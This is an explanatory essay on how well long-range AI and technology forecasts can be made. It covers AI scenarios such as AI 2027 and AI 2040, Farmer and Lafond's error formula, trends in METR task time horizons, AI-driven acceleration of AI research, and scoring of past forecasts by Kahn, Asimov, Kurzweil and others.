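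In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast this happens. They reject the idea that superhuman AI would sweep existing society aside. Their position builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, which counts even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal".

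Medicine is one of their examples. Some people predict that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. Others reply that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials will cause delays, but they think the analysis should start there and go on to ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and how regulators could change their procedures.

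If this is correct, the date on which AI reaches some ability is a poor guide to when people will feel its effects. Scenarios can show this by varying AI progress and its effects separately. AI progress slows in both Slow Burn and "Open Frontier", another of the British scenarios. But in Open Frontier, people adopt AI much more widely, many more lose their jobs, and the harm is hard to contain with security measures.

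Kapoor and colleagues also call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Much of the work of building resilience can start without a forecast date. They still see a role for forecasting. They want early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, and plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced.

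People who expect slower change and people who expect faster change disagree mostly about whether very capable AI could get around slow institutions. An AI that could predict a drug's effects accurately enough might make some trials unnecessary, but regulators would still have to accept its predictions. Forecasters can't use a date for AGI or a trend in test scores to determine how quickly regulators would do that.

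### *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*

The two best-known recent AI scenarios come largely from the same people but have different purposes. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how superhuman AI would arrive. They wrote the story one period at a time, beginning with the months up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then threw that draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people.

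The first ending written for *AI 2027* follows a race between AI developers. A more hopeful ending, added later, starts from roughly the same situation, but the race slows down. *AI 2027* states that neither ending is a recommendation and that its goal is accuracy. It is therefore a dated prediction in the form of a story, and forecasters have already begun to score it.

The title of *AI 2027* is easy to misread as a median forecast. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI when they published it, but that their medians were somewhat later. Both can be true, because a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, but still think AGI will probably arrive after 2027.

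The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, is mainly a plan. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) called it a description of what should happen rather than what will. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, AI companies make their research public, and the world delays superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. If the two governments had not acted, superintelligence would have arrived in the scenario in 2030.

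The year 2040 is therefore a policy choice within the story. *AI 2040* is still partly a conditional forecast, because the AI Futures Project expects the later events to follow if governments adopt the plan. Nobody will be able to score that forecast unless governments do something close to what the plan recommends.

The main reason for writing a plan as a story was to find its weaknesses. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from the writing of *AI 2040*. The writers wanted the United States and China to pause AI development before either had a superhuman programmer, but realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added an emergency programme earlier in the story to develop it. This also changed which policies they thought governments should pursue first.

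A plan can pass this test and still be bad. The AI Futures Project compares the test to asking a construction company for a blueprint, which helps expose unrealistic bids but is not enough reason to award the contract.

### Detail and probability

Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely, or at best equally likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). But readers often find a detailed scenario more convincing because the details make it easier to imagine.

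In 1982 Kahneman and fellow psychologist Amos Tversky demonstrated this with professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability on average, although its scenario could not happen without the first group's also happening.

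Scenario writers can make the same error. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that people may overestimate the likelihood of a future after describing it in great detail, and may become more confident while still confused about parts they have skipped. Readers also can't tell from a story how sure its writers are of each event, since it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability".

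One remedy is to write several scenarios. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) explains that planners who use only one scenario are more likely to anchor, or judge everything from their first estimate. Larsen's *Plan A* (2026) calls for many competing scenarios, some that predict and some that recommend. Writing them in the detail Larsen has in mind would take a lot of work. *AI 2040* alone took up most of the AI Futures Project's time for a year.

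The objection that scenarios are improbable is weaker when they are used to test a plan. A fire drill is useful even if no fire ever follows the route in the drill. A scenario is useful in the same way if preparing for it also helps in other futures, but planners can't establish that from a single unlikely scenario.

A more serious problem is that people seldom score scenarios. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to combine elements of all five of its scenarios, so almost nothing that happens by 2030 could prove the set wrong. Users therefore have no equivalent of a Brier score for judging whose scenarios deserve attention. The office also makes ordinary forecasts. For example, it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, but it gives no probability that anyone could score later.

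### Reviews of scenario exercises

Scenarios might help people make better decisions even if they cannot be right or wrong, but the European Environment Agency's review of 52 studies found little compelling evidence for the large benefits that people often claim. Lempert, who co-wrote the review, was not hostile to the method.

Only one of the studies measured how scenarios affected an organisation's performance. It found that in the British water supply and IT consulting industries, companies that used scenarios tended to have higher profits and returns on capital. The link may not be causal, since successful companies may have more time and money for planning.

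There was some evidence that scenarios help people learn. At workshops in California, water managers came to understand the challenges of climate change better and changed their views on how to respond. But managers in other organisations rejected scenarios that presented threats with no workable response. Readers might also reject AI scenarios that end in human extinction unless the writers offer a workable response.

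Scenarios have a mixed record of preparing people for surprises. A review of 20 studies of American national security found that they mostly extended current concerns into the future. In a comparison of 22 scenario studies, only 11 included a sudden break from existing trends, and none of the studies based on formal models did. The most common method, which builds scenarios from two main uncertainties, tends to exclude combinations that look inconsistent at first. The British and CFG teams considered more uncertainties but also removed combinations they found implausible.

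People seem to benefit more from helping to create scenarios, which can make them question their assumptions, than from reading the published results. This favours workshops and role-playing exercises, which Avin recommends, over long written scenarios, which most readers had no part in creating.

The most important claim for robust decision-making is that it leads to strategies less likely to fail when something unexpected happens. The review found almost no evidence on whether this is true. No study had thoroughly tested whether the strategies of organisations that used scenario analysis later held up.

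## Why errors grow as the horizon lengthens

A forecast that extends a trend can be wrong because of later surprises or because the forecaster misjudged the trend. Surprises partly cancel out over time, but the error from a misjudged trend grows every year. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated how large these errors should be at each horizon and checked the result against the costs of 53 technologies.

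### The error formula

Moore's law began as a prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Farmer and Lafond used a more general version, in which any technology improves by roughly the same percentage every year, though some improve much faster than others. The logarithm of its performance then rises by roughly the same amount every year. They modelled this as a random walk with drift:

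*y*ₙₑₓₜ = *y* + *μ* + *n*

Here *y* is the logarithm of this year's performance, *μ* (the drift) is the average yearly change, and *n* is the coming year's surprise. Surprises average zero and have a standard deviation of *K*. If *K* is 0.1, performance typically ends the year about 10% above or below the level the drift alone would give. Farmer and Lafond worked with costs, but the mathematics is the same.

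In a random walk, each year starts where the last one ended, so a surprise has a permanent effect. A breakthrough in 2027, for example, would still raise performance in 2037. The usual alternative treats each year's result as scatter around a fixed trend line, so one good year has no effect on the next. Farmer and Lafond preferred the random walk partly because it gave more accurate forecasts, especially at short horizons.

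The forecaster does not know the true drift and has to estimate it by averaging the changes in the past *m* years. The forecast for *τ* years ahead is today's level plus *τ* times this estimate. The forecast error is therefore

*τ* × (true drift − estimated drift) + (sum of the next *τ* surprises)

The surprises are independent, so their variances add up to *τK*². The estimated drift is an average of *m* changes, so its variance is *K*²/*m*. Multiplying the estimate by *τ* multiplies its variance by *τ*², which gives *τ*²*K*²/*m*. Past surprises cause the mistake in the drift and future ones cause the rest, so the two variances also add:

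mean squared error = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The table applies this to a forecaster with ten years of data. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. The last column converts the typical error into a ratio between the actual and predicted levels for a technology with a *K* of 0.1.

| Years ahead (*τ*) | Future surprises (*τ*) | Mistaken drift (*τ*²/10) | Typical error | Ratio if *K* = 0.1 |
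|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.05*K* | 1.11 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.7*K* | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.5*K* | 1.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 7.7*K* | 2.2 |

At one year, almost all the error comes from the coming year's surprise. Error in the estimated drift contributes as much as the yearly surprises once the forecast looks as far ahead as the data go back, and more beyond that. A longer record reduces only the error from the drift. Even someone who knew the drift exactly would have a typical error of *K*√*τ*.

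### Testing the formula

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. For each of the others, they pretended to be in a past year, estimated the drift from the five most recent yearly changes, and predicted the cost in every later year on record. This produced 6,391 predictions, looking up to twenty years ahead.

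The errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the formula implied. Surprises tended to come in runs, with one year of unusually fast progress often following another, so good and bad years cancelled out less than if they had been independent. A version of the formula that allows for these runs fitted the errors well across all twenty horizons. For a forecaster with ten years of data, it raises the estimate of the typical error from 4.5*K* to 5.9*K* at ten years and from 7.7*K* to 10.4*K* at twenty.

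Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of these runs to match the errors, so the fit is partly a result of that choice. When they estimated the strength directly from the individual cost records, they got a much lower value, which did not fit the errors well. But they had only one number to adjust, and they could easily have found that no single value worked at every horizon.

The choice of technologies probably makes progress look more predictable than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether its cost had fallen, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. They dropped nuclear power, among others, whose cost had risen. Even among the 53 technologies they kept, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted when forecasts looked more than eleven years ahead, although few records were long enough to test this.

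The solar panel forecast in "How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" shows how wide a range a long-term forecast may need. Based on 33 yearly price changes up to 2013, it projected that the price would keep falling by about 10% a year, from $0.82 per watt to about $0.15 in 2030. The 95% range for 2030 was roughly $0.02 to $1.18, with a 5% chance that the price would not fall at all. That range is too wide for a factory's budget but still useful to a government deciding whether to take solar power seriously.

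Replacing time with a more direct cause of progress does not seem to make forecasts much more accurate. *Experience curves* predict cost from the total amount manufacturers have produced so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared them with forecasts based on time and found that the two methods' errors were usually similar in size and in the same direction.

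### The trend in task time horizons

AI's closest equivalent to these cost records is METR's series of task time horizons. In 2025, METR estimated that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Part of the difference comes from the choice of models and tasks, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) showed by comparing an old set of 170 tasks with a revised set of 228.

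| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

METR had not retested the earliest models, so the top right figure combines old and new measurements. The November estimate of about 110 days is well within the table's range.

Under the error formula, a forecast five years ahead has a typical error of 2.9*K* with seven years of data and 4.2*K* with two. A forecaster should therefore use all the data if the drift has stayed the same. But if progress sped up in 2024, the older data will make the forecast too low. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved with longer records, up to the sixteen years they tested. This suggests that most of their technologies had fairly stable trends, but forecasters can't assume the same of AI.

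### Distant levels and nearby dates

The choice between 7 and 3.6 months has very different effects on forecasts of levels and dates.

| Forecast | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth after one year | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |
| Growth after five years | 380-fold | 104,000-fold |
| Time to three doublings | 21 months | 11 months |
| Time to ten doublings | 70 months | 36 months |

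Kinniment and colleagues measured task time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. From there, a trend that doubles every 7 months reaches tasks of about five working years by late 2031, while one that doubles every 3.6 months reaches tasks of about 1,400 working years. The projected levels differ about 3-fold after one year and 270-fold after five. Projected dates differ much less, since ten doublings take 70 months on the slower trend and 36 on the faster one.

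Forecast levels diverge because every extra doubling multiplies the difference between them. The forecast dates of a milestone differ by a ratio of a little under two, however far away it is. Levels far ahead are therefore much less certain than the dates of nearby milestones. The dates of remote milestones are also hard to predict, since a milestone fifty doublings away would arrive in 15 years on one trend and 29 on the other.

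Farmer and Lafond's data show a similar contrast between fast and slow technologies. With ten years of data, their simple formula gives a typical ten-year error of a factor of 2.9 for transistor costs and 2.0 for solar panel costs. But transistor costs fell by almost 40% a year, so their error equals only about two years of progress, compared with almost seven for solar panels. The transistor forecast is therefore less accurate about the cost on a given date but more accurate about when the cost will reach a given level.

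Mistakes in measuring today's models matter less than mistakes in the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the uncertainty in METR's estimates of how long people take to complete each task. Plausible errors in these estimates could make every model's task time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but they changed the doubling time by less than 10%. At the current pace, an error that size in the time horizon moves a milestone by about four months. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a difference that might distort the trend.

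Forecasters also have to decide what level a milestone requires, but this choice, too, has little effect on nearby dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used the amount AI speeds up programming to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain had to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. Raising the requirement from 20 times to 32 would add less than four months.

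Their overall forecasts were much less certain than this calculation. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030. Halstead's 90% date was 2050 and Lifland's was 2070. Under Kokotajlo's other assumptions, arrival in 2070 would require a doubling time of about ten years instead of five months. Anyone who considers such a late date plausible must think the trend could slow drastically or stop, which a formula with constant drift does not allow.

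### Trends that bend or break

In *Long-term forecasting and evaluation*, Granger and Jeon (2007) expected simple trend curves to dominate long-range forecasting, but warned that the curves would break at unpredictable points and the forecasts would eventually become unsatisfactory.

Even a gradual bend in the trend can cause large errors. If the drift rises unnoticed by an amount *c* each year, the forecast will be too low by *cτ*²/2 after *τ* years. Looking twice as far ahead quadruples this error, while a fixed mistake in the drift would only double it. Some of the 53 technologies had clear breaks, but Farmer and Lafond found that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecast errors grow faster than the formula predicts.

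Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows the effect of a change in the pace of AI progress. In January, the best model had a task time horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, in case progress had sped up, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for a new model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in March, Cotra guessed that the best time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Her forecast had more than quadrupled, though that is only a little over two doublings.

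The acceleration may not extend to every kind of work. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found it in three, which mostly covered programming and mathematics. AI companies have concentrated on these subjects, where a computer can easily check a model's answers and reward correct ones during training. The fourth showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

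A trend can also bend because of the units used to measure it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are not much harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may have made progress in those years look faster than it was but cannot explain rapid growth since then.

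Growth may slow again. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect the computing power used in training and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which would slow AI progress unless automated research made up for it. Companies have also quickly increased the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning, but that share can't exceed 100%.

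### Measures that saturate

A trend also becomes useless for forecasting if its measure can no longer register progress. Most benchmarks are sets of questions, and a model that answers all of them correctly cannot improve its score. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A five-year forecast of a test score may therefore extend three years past the point when the test stops measuring improvement.

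METR's task time horizon has no maximum, but METR has too few long tasks to measure high values precisely. Its revised set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of these and estimated the times for the rest. For the February model that changed Cotra's mind, the 95% range for the time horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours. The data were therefore consistent with almost no improvement since January or with a more than tenfold improvement.

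Small choices in the analysis also matter more when models fail few of the test tasks. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in early 2026. The correction cut the estimated task time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. Because such an error affects some models more than others, it alters the trend as well as the individual estimates.

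Harder tasks can extend the measure, but timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. New tasks also make it harder to score old forecasts. The 27-hour figure from November comes from new tasks, so it cannot show whether Cotra's 24-hour forecast or her guess of more than 100 hours was closer for the original ones.

Task length may not be a meaningful measure for very long tasks. Cotra notes that people can seldom divide an hour of debugging among several programmers, but can usually divide a month-long project. She compares large projects to a school test of 100 thirty-second questions, which takes 50 minutes but is really a series of short tasks. If AI systems can divide up large projects and manage the pieces, a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully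 work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly could take two months.

A measure can also keep rising while becoming a worse guide to what people want to predict. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates of task time horizons at 80% success with data on real work inside AI companies. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, or about five doublings, real work would lag the benchmark by 18 months at a 3.6-month doubling time. But Naam found that the gap at OpenAI had widened between June and October 2026. If it keeps widening, time horizons on real work are growing more slowly than on the benchmark, and forecasts that use the benchmark's doubling time will be too early by a growing margin.

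### AI that speeds up AI research

AI increasingly helps to invent its successors, unlike most technologies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigated how much this has sped up progress at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

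The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

Feedback of this kind can make each doubling faster than the last. The table starts with a doubling time of 3.6 months and shows what happens if each doubling takes 10% more or 10% less time than the one before.

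| Each doubling takes | Time to ten doublings | Growth after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 57 months | About 1,250-fold |
| The same time | 36 months | About 104,000-fold |
| 10% less time than the last | 23 months | No finite answer |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months. Nothing can improve without limit, so the calculation must fail before then, but it doesn't show when. Data from the first few doublings would barely distinguish the three rows, since the third doubling would take 4.4, 3.6 or 2.9 months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead consider disagreement over this kind of acceleration a major weakness of forecasts that use task time horizons, because it can lead to vastly different predictions.

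Forecasters reacted strongly to METR's findings. Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Such a large revision in three months is evidence that these forecasts depend heavily on the strength of the feedback.

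### Deliberate slowdowns

The error formula treats good and bad surprises as equally likely. But a decision to slow AI development would push progress in only one direction, and governments are more likely to make that decision if progress alarms them. Past growth rates contain little information about whether they will do so.

A slowdown also affects forecasts of levels more than forecasts of dates. If everyone stopped improving AI for a year and then resumed at the old pace, every later milestone would arrive a year late. A measure that doubles every 3.6 months would be at a tenth of its predicted level on any later date.

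The AI Futures Project deals with this by making its forecasts conditional. Its August dates assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, and its November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Readers who want to know what will happen have to estimate for themselves how likely those conditions are to hold.

### Forecasts that change behaviour

Moore's law became a target for the industry it described. Chipmakers and their equipment suppliers used it to plan what to have ready and when, and from the 1990s they published shared roadmaps based on it. A company that fell behind the predicted pace could expect to lose customers to one that kept up. The trend was therefore steady partly because companies worked to maintain it, and other technologies may not have an industry doing the same.

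AI forecasts could speed up or slow down AI progress. A forecast that AGI is near may attract investment, which pays for more computing power and brings AGI nearer. The same forecast may persuade governments to restrict development, which would delay AGI. Measurements can have similar effects. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress, and Cotra reports that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. If Anthropic slowed down because it had crossed the threshold, measuring the acceleration would have helped to end it.

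This also makes such forecasts hard to score. If a forecast of dangerous AI by 2030 persuades governments to delay it until 2035, the forecast will count as wrong even if it would have come true without their action.

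## How accurate past long-range technology forecasts were

Old technology forecasts are hard to score because it is often unclear what the forecaster meant or what happened. Muehlhauser studied forecasts made at least ten years ahead to learn how far Open Philanthropy could rely on its own forecasts, but found that past exercises taught him little. Hit rates differ enormously between sets of forecasts, partly because people scored them by different rules and partly because some forecasts were much easier than others. When researchers scored near and distant forecasts the same way, the distant ones were usually less accurate, but the size of the drop varied greatly.

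### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

Muehlhauser gave seven reasons why the accuracy of past long-range forecasts is hard to assess, the first of which is vague wording. One 1964 forecast was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. If "wide" means thousands of people, the forecast came true decades earlier than if it means billions. By contrast, a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is precise enough to check.

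Even a precise forecast can be impossible to check without the right records. One forecast from 1967 was that about 232 million Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, but two sources of population data disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people 15 and over.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Verbal estimates are a poor substitute because they are vague. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

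Most forecasting exercises had no baseline, such as a poll of educated people taken at the time or a simple continuation of past trends. Without one, a high hit rate may only mean that the forecaster chose easy subjects. Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate, because few organisers planned to check the forecasts. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people behind the most prominent studies never did. When one method did better than another, researchers could seldom tell whether the method was responsible, because they had not assigned methods to forecasters at random.

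His last reason was that the forecasts in these studies may not resemble the ones a funder needs. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote theirs quickly, often about events with no clear past frequency, which should make them less accurate. But many of the staff had trained in calibration, and few earlier forecasters had.

To improve the evidence, Muehlhauser commissioned Carie Mullins, who had worked on an earlier large review, to study at least 400 long-range forecasts. Her 2018 study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which led to odd results. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The study scored it as wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Many forecasts that weren't about when something would first happen, such as predictions that something would not happen,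 received a date error of zero. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study, but thought other researchers could rescore the forecasts.

### Large collections of technology forecasts

Mullins's earlier review, written for the US Department of Defense in 2012, is one of the largest of its kind. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 of them specific enough to assess, and was able to check 1,055 against what happened. Forecasts from six of the eight methods the team compared did better than random guesses. This is weak evidence of skill, because Muehlhauser did not find the team's model of random guessing convincing.

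Mullins and her colleagues also published a journal article on the project, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). It counted a forecast as successful if the event happened close enough to the predicted year. Kott and Perconti explain that this meant within 30% of the forecast horizon in either direction, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years. About 38–39% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of one to five years and six to ten years, but only 14% did beyond ten years.

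The drop in accuracy is more surprising than it looks because the allowed error grew with the horizon. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, errors grow more slowly than the horizon, so this rule should have made distant forecasts of a steady trend easier to get right. Many of the distant forecasts may have been about events that never happened, or technologies with no steady trend.

But the near and distant forecasts may have differed in more than time horizon. No one can check whether a fifteen-year forecast came true on time until about fifteen years after it was made, so the distant forecasts probably came from an earlier period. Forecasters may also have relied more on opinion at long horizons. Of nine characteristics, only horizon and method significantly affected accuracy, and quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones.

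Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This is a reason for caution about surveys that ask AI researchers when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, since experts predicted dates less well. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, so adding a few years to every forecast would not have improved them overall.

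### Innovations and weapons decades ahead

In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reported how a panel rated the list.

Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) had eight experts from industry and universities independently score each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts averaged 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst rated.

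The 45% result is hard to judge because nobody recorded how obvious the list looked in 1967, but it was worse than Kahn and Wiener expected. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. That statement is ambiguous, but they also printed a second list of "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. This implies probabilities of about 17% to 83%. Muehlhauser reasoned that they must have given each item on the main list more than an 83% chance.

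A forecaster who gave all hundred innovations on Kahn and Wiener's list a 90% chance and got 45 right would have a Brier score of 0.45, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Kahn and Wiener could identify plausible technologies but greatly overestimated how many would arrive in time.

The 1967 forecasts that Albright reviewed were about 80% correct for computers and communication, but no more than 50% correct in any other field. Albright suggested that computing was more predictable because its costs were already falling steadily at the time.

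Kott and Perconti found a similar pattern in military technology. They collected forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020, from sources ranging from a Pentagon-related think-tank report to a war novel, and reduced them to 81 statements. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements they felt qualified to judge, from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true, with partial credit allowed. Each statement received between four and ten scores.

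Kott and Perconti assessed military technology forecasts with horizons of about 20 to 30 years and found an average accuracy score of 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and other uses of information averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. They concluded that long-term technology forecasts can be quite accurate.

Kott and Perconti scored forecasts much more generously than Fye and colleagues did. They counted a technology if anyone in the world had a tested system, offered one for sale or used one experimentally by 2020, however early it appeared. One statement in a 1996 report was that a cruise missile would be stealthy, though the US Air Force had put a stealthy cruise missile, the AGM-129, into service several years earlier. They also dropped statements that were too vague to assess and removed caveats from the rest, so a forecaster who wrote that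 a weapon was possible if research went well received the same credit as one who promised it.

A small but cleaner test began in 1981, when researchers described 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of these predictions (72%) had proved right thirty years later. Random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the result is probably not luck, but a sensible layperson might have done just as well.

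### Science fiction writers and futurists

The usual examples of long-range forecasts are famous because they were right or embarrassingly wrong. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), tried to avoid this selection bias by choosing people famous for something else. He asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction.

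Arb searched 475 files containing about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. Its scorers marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to follow). The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead. Both percentages exclude ambiguous predictions, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right | Share right, difficult only |
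|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. Heinlein made contradictory predictions about the common cold, writing in one place that people would conquer it and in another that they would still be looking for a cure, so one of the two had to be correct.

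Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, less so by Clarke and not at all by Heinlein. Arb's own verdict, in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), was that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky thought modern AI forecasts should do better, because the writers gave no probabilities and seem to have put little work into their predictions. But he would take the possibility of transformative AI this century seriously even if forecasts of it were only as good as Asimov's.

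The main weakness of this collection is that most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Only 18 difficult predictions about technology had a definite date and a clear outcome. Eleven of those were right, but 18 predictions are too few to say much about long-range forecasting.

Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about technology, reached a much harsher verdict. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored those whose predictions were old and clear enough to assess. Ray Kurzweil got 7% right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Others, including Alvin Toffler, made predictions that were mostly too vague to score.

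The assessments disagree partly because they looked at different forecasters. Professional futurists may be rewarded for bold claims, and Luu found that the poor forecasters tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew little about. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within a decade the annual rise would exceed a year. Luu points out that the actual annual rise was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

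Measured accuracy depends at least as much on how predictions are scored as on who made them or how far ahead they were made. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as off by only a year or two. Luu checked the list that Diamandis cited and got 7%, a gap too large for the choice of forecaster or the forecast horizon to explain.

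Karnofsky cites other scorers, whose results fell between these extremes. They assessed predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009 and 2019. For 2009, roughly as many predictions were true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Because the same person made both sets at the same time, this is unusually direct evidence that forecasts become less accurate as they look further ahead, though the predictions for 2019 may also have been more ambitious.

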